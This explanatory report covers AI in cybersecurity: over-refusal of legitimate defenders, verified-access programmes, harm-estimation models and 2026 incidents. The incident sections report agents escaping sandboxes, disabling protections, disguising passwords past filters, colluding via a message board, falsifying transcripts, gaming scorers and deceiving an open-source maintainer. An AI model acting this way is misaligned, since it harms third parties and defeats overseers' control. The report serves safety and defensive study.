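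All these scores depend on the evaluator knowing which requests an agent should refuse, which is often unclear in security work. A company may hire a penetration tester to attack its systems with permission and find weaknesses before a criminal does. The penetration tester and the criminal can type the same request, and the model can't see the contract that authorizes the penetration tester's work. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could come from someone fixing the software or someone planning to exploit it.

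Jones and colleagues propose sorting targets into three groups. Agents would always help with obvious practice targets and always refuse to attack government, healthcare, power and transport systems. For all other targets, which they say make up most security work, the decision would depend on context. The rule for sensitive sectors would block penetration tests that hospitals and power companies need at least as much as anyone else.

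In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) propose judging a request by its technical content and disregarding its stated purpose. They found that three leading models refused one request but accepted another that asked for the same actions. Their framework considers how much of an attack the response would complete, how much harm the attack could do, how much expertise the response would supply, how much it would help a defender, and how often legitimate users make such requests. Scanning a private codebase for common flaws contributes little to an attack. Writing a working exploit for each flaw contributes much more, and finding live targets and running the exploit against them completes most of the attack.

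This makes decisions more consistent, but experts still have to agree on the ratings, and a developer has to choose a cutoff. Linder and colleagues also acknowledge that judging requests one at a time can miss harm that builds up across many requests.

### The case for refusals, and its costs

A refusal can stop an attack before it starts, even when the attacker uses a computer that the victim can't monitor. Refusals probably matter most against beginners, who have fewer alternatives. In RAND's chatbot trial, refusals slowed beginners down. Linder and colleagues note that a small fraction of attacks causes most of the damage, so a developer could prevent a lot of harm, with little disruption to defenders, by refusing only a few very dangerous kinds of request that defenders rarely make.

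Refusals may delay an attacker's access to a new ability by some months, because the open-weight models that attackers can switch to trail the best closed ones. The delay has some value if defenders use it to fix their systems.

Refusals meant to stop attackers can also block defenders. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests from a competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every request had a legitimate purpose, but three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them overall. The rate was 43.8% for system hardening, which means fixing weaknesses in a machine's settings, and 34.3% for malware analysis. These rates include vague, unhelpful answers as well as flat rejections.

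Models refused students' requests more often when they mentioned authorisation (21.8%) than when they didn't (11.6%). This is partly understandable, since criminals can make the same claim, but it means that honest defenders can't solve the problem by explaining that they have permission.

Refusals could do more harm when the defender is an autonomous agent than when it is a student. Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent might fail silently during an incident, leaving a system exposed while reporting the work as done. They didn't test agents, so this is a prediction.

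Complaints about refusals have continued with newer tools. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported in April that Claude Code had begun blocking vulnerability research it had accepted days earlier. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) described high refusal rates for defenders across the leading models.

### Verified access for security professionals

OpenAI and Anthropic now try to establish outside the conversation whether a user is authorised. Jones and colleagues explain that an agent can't do this alone because it has no reliable way to check a user's claim, and any document it asks for would be easy to forge. Under verified access, the company checks the customer's identity and then relaxes the safeguards on that account.

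OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) shows how much completion rates can vary between model versions and access tiers. OpenAI measured how often its models completed advanced requests, such as those for gaining higher privileges or getting past a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these requests with its standard safeguards and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue, the access tier recommended for most defenders. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less and available only through the stricter Daybreak Red tier, completed 95.0%. Its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed 57.3%.

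Daybreak Blue removes the external filters that screen requests, so the small rise from 1.5% to 2.0% suggests that the model's own training caused nearly all the refusals on this test. An approved defender could still be refused often. But OpenAI selected advanced requests for the test, and Sol may be far more helpful with routine defensive work. A model can also complete a request poorly. GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than Sol at finding vulnerabilities and writing reports on them, which OpenAI attributes to shorter, less detailed reports.

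Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers:

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Organisations, up to 75 users |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure and research into the most severe techniques | Organisations, up to 25 users |

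Anthropic reviews applications for the top tier with the US government. That tier lets a few vetted teams do the kind of work on power grids that Jones and colleagues want agents to always refuse. Some activities, including extortion and the mass destruction of data, remain off limits to everyone. Anthropic had earlier made the same distinction between "prohibited" uses, which almost never have a defensive purpose, and "high risk dual use", which approved customers could unlock.

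Verification creates obstacles for the people it is meant to help. Individuals can't get Anthropic's Red Team Access, so an independent penetration tester has to apply as a business and supply evidence such as accreditations or client references. Anthropic aims to review applications for that tier within two weeks but currently takes longer, which is too slow for a company already under attack. Customers must normally let Anthropic retain their data, which is difficult for anyone handling a client's confidential breach. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page for October adds that the company is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, and that it considers whether someone could compel an applicant to hand over access. A private company is thus deciding which defenders get the best tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over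 cyber risk on Friday* reports that about 100 security researchers made a similar objection to an earlier US restriction on Anthropic's Fable 5, arguing that it took the best models from defenders without removing any real risk.

Another objection is that an identity check establishes only who opened the account, which a dishonest employee could misuse or a thief could take over. Both companies have responded with stronger login requirements, and OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since September. OpenAI accepts that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risk "whether from misuse or misalignment", and advises customers to run them in isolated environments without access to sensitive production systems.

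Joining one of these programmes changes the tool a company is assessing, so refusal rates measured on the standard version no longer apply. The change may also affect more people than the company intended. On Anthropic's Team plans, approval covers every user, including those who never do security work. Enterprise customers can restrict access by role, and Anthropic advises them to treat each grant like any other privileged access.

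## Models that turn test results into estimates of harm

A security team can't tell how much more damage to expect from attacks just by knowing that an agent solves most capture-the-flag challenges and rarely refuses harmful requests. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) pointed out that no cybersecurity benchmark linked particular scores to concrete threats, such as a model helping a professional hacker break into critical infrastructure.

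Some developers have put numbers in their safety policies, but these measure different things. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) cites Magic, whose threshold is a tenfold fall in the cost of attacks, and xAI, whose definition of a catastrophe starts at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A test score alone can't show whether a model has reached either level.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the research organisation SaferAI, tries to connect test results to harm. It estimates annual losses from nine kinds of attack in three situations: attackers have no useful AI, they have the best AI of late 2025, or they have an AI that saturates two benchmarks.

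### Nine scenarios and one formula

The team combined types of attacker, target and method, then dropped combinations that were unrealistic, historically rare, nearly identical to others or unlikely to gain much from AI.

| Attacker | Aim | Estimated loss with late-2025 AI |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur | Divert a small firm's invoice payments through phishing | Rose most |
| One to three criminals | Steal data using bought passwords, then extort the owner | Rose |
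| One to three criminals | Steal small firms' passwords and sell them | Rose |
| Crime group | Knock a bank's or retailer's online services offline | Rose |
| Crime group | Hold a small or medium-sized company to ransom | Rose |
| Crime group | Hold a large company to ransom | Fell |
| State-level team | Cause power cuts at a small electricity utility | Rose |
| State-level team | Cause power cuts at a large electricity utility | Rose |
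| Top state unit | Steal designs from a defence contractor | Fell |

For each scenario, the expected annual loss L is a product of four factors:

L = N × A × P × H

N is the number of attackers, A is the number of attempts each makes in a year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and H is the average loss from a successful attack, in dollars. P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ, where k is the number of steps in the attack and each p is the probability of completing a step if the previous one succeeded. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics. A scenario includes only the tactics whose failure would stop the attack.

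The harm due to AI is the loss with AI minus the loss without it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses almost the same formula, but with a single term for the volume of attacks in place of N × A. Separating the factors shows why AI could raise losses without making any individual attack more likely to succeed. It might bring in new attackers, let existing ones try more often or make each success more expensive for the victim.

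### From a benchmark score to a probability

Murray and colleagues considered more than 20 benchmarks and chose Cybench and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws from programmes that pay researchers to report them. They matched each factor to one of the two, using BountyBench to help estimate the chance of getting into a company's network, for example, and Cybench to help estimate the size of the ransom. They accept that the size of a ransom probably has little to do with either benchmark.

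There are no data on how a higher score changes these factors, so the study relies on expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting specialists' judgements. The team approached 43 security experts, and nine took part. They imagined attackers who had an AI that could solve every task up to a given difficulty. For each factor, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their answers in a workshop and estimated again.

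With ten factors and five tasks from each benchmark, every expert had to produce 50 sets of estimates for a single scenario. SaferAI's follow-up post, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, reports that this took eight weeks and cost $10,000. The human experts therefore covered only ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. For the other eight scenarios, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts, and a human specialist checked the answers for implausible values.

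The team also had to use some judgement to place a real AI system on the difficulty scale. The best BountyBench result they knew of came from Codex running OpenAI's o3, which had found five of the benchmark's flaws. These were numbers 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 in the team's difficulty ranking of 47 tasks. In their model, an AI can solve every task easier than the hardest one it can solve, so they counted this scattered result as the ability to solve the 14 easiest.

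To reflect the experts' uncertainty in the final estimate, the study turns each expert's answers into a probability distribution for every factor. A computer picks an expert at random, draws one value per factor from that expert's distributions and multiplies the values together. It repeats this many thousands of times. Because each round uses only one expert, a pessimist's high guesses aren't offset by an optimist's low ones. The results give a range of possible values for the average annual loss, but they don't show how much losses might vary from year to year.

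### The ransomware scenario in dollars

In the scenario that both kinds of expert estimated, a criminal group of about ten people breaks into companies with 75 to 250 employees, steals their data, encrypts their systems and demands a ransom. Without AI, the worldwide loss is:

L = 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

The team arrived at ten groups by starting with an estimated 700 ransomware "affiliates", which carry out attacks with software from larger criminal operators. It multiplied that total by the share it thought were groups of this size, the share that attack companies of this size, and so on. It considered anywhere from 1 to 40 groups plausible. Three methods of calculating attempts per group gave 150, 350 and 400 a year, and the team settled on 200. It calculated the 6.4% chance of success by multiplying the chances of completing each of nine steps, which range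 from 50% to 90%. The loss consists of $650,000 in recovery costs and an average of $165,000 in ransom, assuming 30% of victims pay about $550,000 each.

The AI columns below come from the simulated experts. Apart from the ranges, they show the most common value in the simulation.

| | No AI | Late-2025 AI | AI that saturates both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
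| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | 1.6% | 4.4% |
| Recovery cost per success | $650,000 | $703,000 | $761,000 |
| Share of victims who pay | 30% | 34% | 30% |
| Ransom when a victim pays | $550,000 | $627,000 | $625,000 |
| Annual loss | $102 million | $103 million | $196 million |
| 5th to 95th percentile of annual loss | not given | $9 million to $1.7 billion | $30 million to $2.9 billion |

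The first column isn't comparable with the others, so the table doesn't show that late-2025 AI made attacks fail more often or added almost nothing to losses. The first column multiplies nine best guesses to get the chance of success, while the others report the most common result of a simulation. In most rounds of the simulation, at least one of the nine steps gets a low value, which lowers the whole product. A few rounds produce very high values, which raise the average but not the most common result.

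Multiplying the most likely values in the AI columns, as in the first column, gives success rates of about 11% and 14% and annual losses of roughly $260 million and $590 million. The losses are about 2.5 and 6 times the $102 million estimated without AI. Murray and colleagues warn that combining most likely values this way is statistically unsound, so these results are useful only for comparison with that figure.

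The ranges matter more than any of these totals. For late-2025 AI, the top of the range is about 200 times the bottom, and the range overlaps heavily with the one for saturating AI. The estimated loss without AI is also uncertain. It would have been $179 million if the team had chosen 350 attempts a year instead of 200.

AI models have also improved a lot since the team ran its simulations in October 2025. The last column is probably a better guide to late 2026 than the middle one, but the risk model gives the same estimate for an AI that can barely complete the hardest benchmark tasks as for one that can do far harder ones.

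### Where the experts disagreed

The human experts expected AI to increase losses much more than the simulated experts did, in places by more than a factor of ten. The two groups agreed quite well on probabilities, with the simulated estimates within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. But for quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated estimates were up to 70% lower. Quantities have no upper limit, so estimates of them can differ more, and the differences multiply together.

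The human experts disagreed about quantities too. Some thought AI would bring in new ransomware groups. Others replied that technical skill isn't the main barrier, because criminal operators want affiliates with money and a reputation, and one operator had demanded a deposit of one bitcoin. The experts also disagreed about how many attacks groups would attempt. Some expected AI to save groups a lot of technical work, while others doubted that groups would want the attention more attacks would bring.

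Both the simulated and the human experts made odd errors. The simulated experts sometimes gave a lower risk for an AI that could solve a harder task, even though that AI could by definition also solve the easier ones. One human expert gave a value that was a third of the no-AI figure, apparently because they had overlooked that figure.

*Scalable Delphi* (2026) argues for simulated panels because language models have learned from a lot of technical material and are cheap enough to make risk estimates routine. But agreement with human experts is only a weak test of the panels' accuracy, since the experts may be wrong. The simulated panel's low totals are a particular concern because eight of the nine scenarios had no other estimates.

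It also produced the two results in which late-2025 AI reduced the estimated loss, for ransomware against large companies and for espionage against a defence contractor. The simulated experts reasoned that the AI would slow skilled attackers down or mislead them. That is plausible for a top state unit, which has little to learn from a mediocre assistant, but such a unit could also stop using a tool that didn't help. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this and identify a second cause of the lower estimates. The simulated experts often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the no-AI estimates had. Cutting off a range's long upper tail lowers its average even if the most likely value stays the same. At least part of the reduction therefore comes from the method and is poor evidence that AI reduced harm.

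### Attackers who improve the agent after the test

An attacker who obtains an agent can keep improving it, so an estimate of harm should use the score the agent reaches after those improvements. The model instead treats an AI system's benchmark score as fixed.

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) measured how much an adversary could improve an agent on a small computing budget. They allowed an imagined adversary eight hours on an H100, a high-end Nvidia chip, with no help from a stronger model or outside expert. The agent's score on a set of capture-the-flag challenges rose by more than 40% relative to its starting score. An increase of that size would take an agent from solving 50 out of 100 tasks to solving more than 70.

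Wei and colleagues argue that hacking suits this kind of improvement because an attacker usually knows at once whether an attempt has worked and can make a lot of money from success. They also note that although an attacker can retry endlessly against a copied file, a live system may lock the account after a few failures.

The size of the gain may not carry over to current agents. The experiment used a fairly small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-Coder, and measured the gain on 36 challenges from a competition for high-school students. Stronger agents may already score near the maximum on such a test. The direction of the error is clearer, because a fixed test gives a lower bound on what a determined attacker can achieve. A harm model that starts from the test score will therefore also underestimate the attacker's capability.

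Other assumptions push the estimates up. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have unrestricted use of the AI, so refusals and account bans don't lower the estimates. They suggest that a later version of their model could multiply the result by the probability that an attacker gets around the safeguards. They also assume that defences stay the same, although companies will presumably strengthen them as attacks increase, in some cases using AI.

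### Measured and judged inputs

Benchmark scores are measured, and so are some of the figures for a world without AI, though these come from imperfect sources. For instance, the recovery cost comes from a Sophos survey, and the share of victims who pay comes from firms that trace or negotiate ransoms. The number of groups, the number of attempts they make and most of the step probabilities are judgements informed by scattered data, because criminals don't report their failed attempts. The effect of AI on each factor, which the models are meant to estimate, is entirely a matter of judgement.

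In one check of the no-AI figures, the team scaled up the scenario's ransom income to cover all ransomware affiliates and got about $600 million a year, not far from an outside estimate of $813 million for 2024. This gives some reason to trust the order of magnitude of those figures, but it doesn't test the estimated effect of AI. According to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI had not yet compared the models with real incident data.

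A commenter on that post questioned whether the multiplication helps. He argued that experts would give better answers if someone simply described the AI to them and asked how much damage it would cause. They could allow for effects that the formula leaves out, such as more attackers adopting a profitable method or victims improving their defences after heavy losses. Experts who agree on each narrow question might still reject the total, and the formula would hide that disagreement.

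SaferAI replied that its experts found narrow questions easier, and that people asked about total damage may each picture a different attack. It conceded that combining the answers in the model might cancel the gain in clarity, and said it would like to try both methods. The commenter is probably right about the total, because the factors clearly influence one another but the model treats them as independent. The detailed version still makes it easier to see which assumption affects a result most, and a critic can change that assumption and recalculate.

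*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the research organisation GovAI, addresses harm more directly. It reports a survey of security experts and skilled forecasters about data-destroying worms, programs like WannaCry and NotPetya that spread between computers by themselves. When respondents assumed that AI had made the rare exploits behind such worms widely available, their median estimate of total annual damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. Their median probability of at least one attack costing $10 billion or more in 2026 roughly tripled. The sample was small, and GovAI stresses the uncertainty. Estimating the probability of such a costly attack is valuable because an average loss can hide a small chance of disaster, a weakness that Murray and colleagues acknowledge in their own model.

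### Use by a single organisation

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The ransomware total covers all victims worldwide of a certain kind of group. A company can't find its own share by dividing that total, because exposure varies so much between companies.

Applying the model's relative increase to another company is not much more reliable. Suppose a company expects four serious attempts a year, each with a 5% chance of causing an $800,000 loss. Its expected annual loss is $160,000. Applying the rough 2.5-fold increase from the ransomware scenario would raise that to $400,000, but this estimate would hold only if the company's attackers and defences resembled the ones in the model.

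The breakdown by attack step may be more useful than the dollar totals. The human experts estimated that attackers without AI fail more often at gaining higher permissions than at spreading to other machines, but that attackers with late-2025 AI fail more often at spreading. A company could take that as a reason to check how well it has separated the parts of its network.

Organisations have few established methods for producing their own numerical estimates of harm. *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* (2026) notes that researchers and companies still estimate the likelihood of cyber losses mostly in qualitative terms. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) describes a quantitative method that combines a company's incident frequency with typical losses for its industry, and adjusts the loss estimates as the company records its own losses. The method produces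 a curve showing how likely the annual loss is to exceed any given amount.

That model covers only attacks that exploit software vulnerabilities, and it stops at the initial break-in. SaferAI's nine scenarios also cover what happens inside the network, but in all of them the attacker supplies the AI. Neither estimates the loss when a company's own coding agent follows a hidden instruction, oversteps its task or has its credentials stolen.

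## Agents that attacked systems without being told to

SaferAI assumes in its loss estimates that a person decides to attack and uses AI to do it. In 2026, several organisations found that their agents had attacked systems nobody had told them to attack. Most of these cases arose in security tests, where breaking into something was part of the task, but one set of experiments involved agents doing office work.

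### Office work in a simulated company

Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, published in March 2026, describes a fictional company with a working network of servers and applications. Irregular gave three routine jobs at this company to agents built on publicly available models.

In the first job, a lead agent and an analyst agent looked up information in the company's internal wiki. A user asked for a detail that appeared only in a restricted document. The wiki denied the analyst access, and the analyst reported that it couldn't finish. The lead agent rejected this answer and kept pressing. The analyst then found a flaw in the wiki's software, gained administrator access and returned the restricted information.

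Another agent saved files to a backup server when staff asked it to. An attacker posing as a colleague asked it to save a file that contained malware, and the server's endpoint protection blocked the download. In one run, the agent found an administrator's password in a script, used it to turn off the protection and saved the malware.

In the remaining job, an author agent and a reviewer agent worked together to write social media posts from technical documents. A malicious user demanded a post containing login details and falsely claimed that management had approved it. A filter that checks posts for secrets blocked the draft, but in some runs the agents disguised the password so that the filter missed it.

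Irregular writes in its summary that agents behaved offensively in "a meaningful fraction of runs", but gives no number. The agents refused in most runs of the social media job, and the backup agent was also likely to stop once the protection blocked the file. The experiment therefore shows that agents can behave this way, but a company can't use it to estimate how often they will. Irregular doesn't name the models either, so a company can't check whether it uses one of them.

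None of the agents' standing instructions mentioned security or hacking, but they described the tasks as urgent and told agents not to accept errors. The lead agent was also told to overrule its subordinate's objections and find creative ways around obstacles. Irregular argues that developers often write such instructions because they help agents finish more tasks. That is plausible, but Irregular reports no comparison with milder wording, so it is unclear from its results how much this pressure contributed to the attacks.

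The wiki case is the clearest example of an unprompted attack. In the other two cases, the users were attackers, and one asked the agents to publish a password, but neither told the agents to defeat a security control.

Irregular's fictional company had an administrator's password in a script and a secret key in its wiki's source code, so Irregular is too generous in saying the company "did everything right" by conventional standards. Many real companies have similar weaknesses, which makes the experiment more realistic, but fixing them would have prevented two of the attacks from working the way they did.

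The results matter for tools with no security purpose, such as writing assistants, which a company would probably not think to assess for offensive misuse. These agents could run code and their models were capable of exploiting software, so their access was a better guide to the risk than their assigned tasks. Testing whether the model refuses harmful requests would also have missed the wiki attack, because the user had only asked for a fact. The agents worked through permitted tools, so much of their activity looked legitimate to the network's defences.

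Irregular recommends explicit stop conditions for when an agent encounters an access restriction, a security control or sensitive data. It warns that adding a line to the prompt does not reliably enforce them.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark for building exploits. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

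To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that block customers from using them for dangerous cyber work. The agents also ran without the production system prompts, which tell a model to stay within bounds, and without the automatic review of risky actions. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox with no direct internet access, but all of them could use an internal service that supplied software packages and was connected to the internet. The agents exploited flaws in this service to get online and also used it as a message board.

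Two researchers from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research went to OpenAI's offices to investigate the agents' behaviour. They estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that were already exposed on the internet. They used stolen credentials and previously unknown flaws to run code on 41 of the company's production servers, gain administrator-level access to a cluster of machines and download four private code repositories. They went from controlling part of one server to high-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. Dubach, citing Hugging Face's technical timeline, reports about 17,600 recovered actions over roughly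 four and a half days. Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes to any software it had shipped.

Much of the trouble began with tasks that may have been impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The longer agents worked, the more likely they were to join the board. Giving agents a large budget can therefore make the test more dangerous, even though it shows their ability more accurately.

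OpenAI's technical report says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. The agents had already worked out how to produce correct answers but believed the scorer would also check how they got them. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

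Some agents recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one that reasoned, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm." That agent paused, but another agent then set a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead. OpenAI concluded that its agents were too willing to adopt goals from one another.

OpenAI had several chances to notice what was happening:

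| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | Incident leaders still didn't understand its significance in early July |
| 27 June | An alert for network scanning, which staff traced to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator control of the package service, which had crashed | OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the known flaws and resumed testing on 7 July |
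| 19 July | An alert for unusual activity involving the package service's credentials | OpenAI stopped the tests and connected them to Hugging Face the next day |

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* reports that Hugging Face disclosed an AI-powered breach on 16 July, after its security team and its own agents had detected and stopped it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer, to ask whether its data was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace some credentials it had found among the agents' files, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the breach.

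OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in nine days after they first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's servers, and about eight weeks after a team first saw agents online. OpenAI's monitoring had raised alerts before the break-in, but staff had an innocent explanation for them, because a test of hacking ability is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking. A company that runs its own security tests could easily make the same mistake.

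OpenAI then shut down the research model and removed the package service from that testing environment. It is also restricting outbound connections and adding separate layers of isolation, so that breaking one doesn't open a path to the internet. It has extended automated monitoring of frontier models' written reasoning to training and evaluations. If responders can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert from this monitoring is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

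OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This is encouraging, but detecting the same behaviour is an easy test because OpenAI improved the monitoring after studying this incident.

OpenAI chose the dates that the outside investigation covered and could redact non-public information. Those dates excluded the early warnings in May and the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts, and they describe these agents as often unreliable. They found that the agents under investigation had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they checked, but OpenAI says the tampering it observed never affected the logs its monitors see.

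### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach, AISI discovered that its own test agents had been acting against real people. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

While comparing two cyber ranges, AISI tested seven models in 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of them. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 runs.

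Those rates are a poor basis for comparing the models. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent. That agent also left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, so the runs weren't independent.

That agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to try to persuade a maintainer, one of the volunteers who look after the project, to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. A diagram from AISI's technical report, reproduced in Willison (2026), suggests that the agent chose the project in the mistaken belief that it was connected to the task.

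AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it considers several cases near misses because people, rather than technical barriers, stopped the attempts. In one case, a member of the public was suspicious and ran the malicious code in an isolated environment.

The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, general security monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network, and AISI ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour. Three days is much faster than OpenAI's eight weeks, but the detection was partly luck, because nobody was watching the evaluation itself and an agent that behaved just as badly over an ordinary connection might not have set off the alert.

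In some runs, AISI had misconfigured the task, so the agent believed it could succeed only by going beyond the intended scope. This can't be the whole explanation, since agents also overstepped in runs where they had what they needed. AISI also hadn't told the agents to avoid deceiving people online, because it hadn't been clear that models trained to behave safely needed to be told.

AISI now requires evaluators to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. It is also adding checks that tasks can be solved as intended, and monitoring that can block an action during a test.

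### Real companies mistaken for part of a test

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic reports in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three real organisations during capture-the-flag challenges. Irregular, which also ran the office experiments, provided the environment for the challenges.

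Anthropic's prompt told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The models had their usual safety training, but Anthropic had not applied the classifiers and monitoring that protect its released products.

| Model | What it did | How it reacted to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
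| Claude Opus 4.7 | Broke into a company with the same name as the fictional target and reached several hundred rows of live data | Recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used credentials stolen from one of them | Considered that it might be online, then decided it was still in a simulation |
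| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the company was real and stopped |

The newest of the three models behaved best, although Anthropic acknowledges that three unrelated incidents can't establish a trend. Anthropic also thinks that even this model went too far before stopping.

The earliest incidents dated from April, so they went unnoticed for about three months. Neither of the two victims Anthropic had reached by the end of July had detected the intrusion. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a much larger review later found four cases in total, all in evaluations built by the same partner.

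Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. That is fair for much of the activity, because the models had orders to attack and false information about where they were, but it is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising that the system was real.

### Containing an evaluation

The false information given to Claude made matters worse, because a model told that it is offline has a reason to treat a real company as part of the exercise. Testers therefore need to check from inside the test environment what an agent can reach, rather than rely on what they have told it or what a supplier has promised. OpenAI's experience shows that this check has to include shared services, because an agent without its own internet connection may still reach the internet through them.

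Testers also need to give agents an acceptable way to give up. An agent that can earn credit only by solving a task has little reason to report that the task is impossible. Testers can remove some broken tasks by checking them carefully beforehand, but the hardest security benchmarks include problems that no one has solved, so they can't always know which tasks are impossible.

Monitoring during the run is the last chance to limit the damage. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI's process depends more on people responding. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes, and they have another 30 to rule out a false alarm. An hour would have been fast enough to interrupt the spread through Hugging Face's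 clusters, which took most of a day, but it might be too slow to stop an agent that can leak a password or delete a database in one action.

Tighter containment makes tests less realistic. A human attacker can look up documentation and download tools, so an agent without internet access may perform worse in a test than it would in a real attack. AISI is trying to keep some realism by allowing only particular connections.

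OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all lost track of what their agents were doing, despite having specialist staff and dedicated test infrastructure. A company that tests a coding agent's hacking ability on a machine connected to its ordinary network is probably taking a larger risk than it realises.

### Whether test conditions resemble ordinary use

Willison found AISI's results "entirely unsurprising" because AISI had removed the classifiers and left internet access open. It is unclear how well such tests apply to a company whose agents have their safeguards on and were never asked to hack anything.

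After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often agents compromise systems outside their task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, using Codex with its production system prompt could reduce the rate to less than 1% of what it was with the simpler prompts used in research. OpenAI also ran its automatic reviewer on records from the incident and found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what Claude did. AISI has seen no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

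Most of these are developers' assessments of their own products, and two of them apply safeguards to behaviour the developers had already studied. The hundredfold reduction may not apply to every product built on the same model, because it came from Codex and its instructions, and a company that builds its own agent has to write its own instructions. If the company tells the agent never to accept failure, as Irregular did, it may lose some of that reduction.

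OpenAI's investigation also found that some of the behaviour came from training. Agents had sometimes been rewarded for getting around the limits of a task, and the research model's agents probed their surroundings more as training went on. The permissive test conditions let this tendency do more damage. Safeguards added later may suppress the tendency without removing it, so it could reappear if a company switches them off or uses a tool that lacks them.

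There is also evidence from settings other than security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, covers Claude's everyday use within the company as well as evaluations. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, worked around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and bypassed limits on its tool for reading web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

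Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal impact and were much less serious than the intrusions it reported earlier. It notified the agencies and briefed the White House. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has also cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

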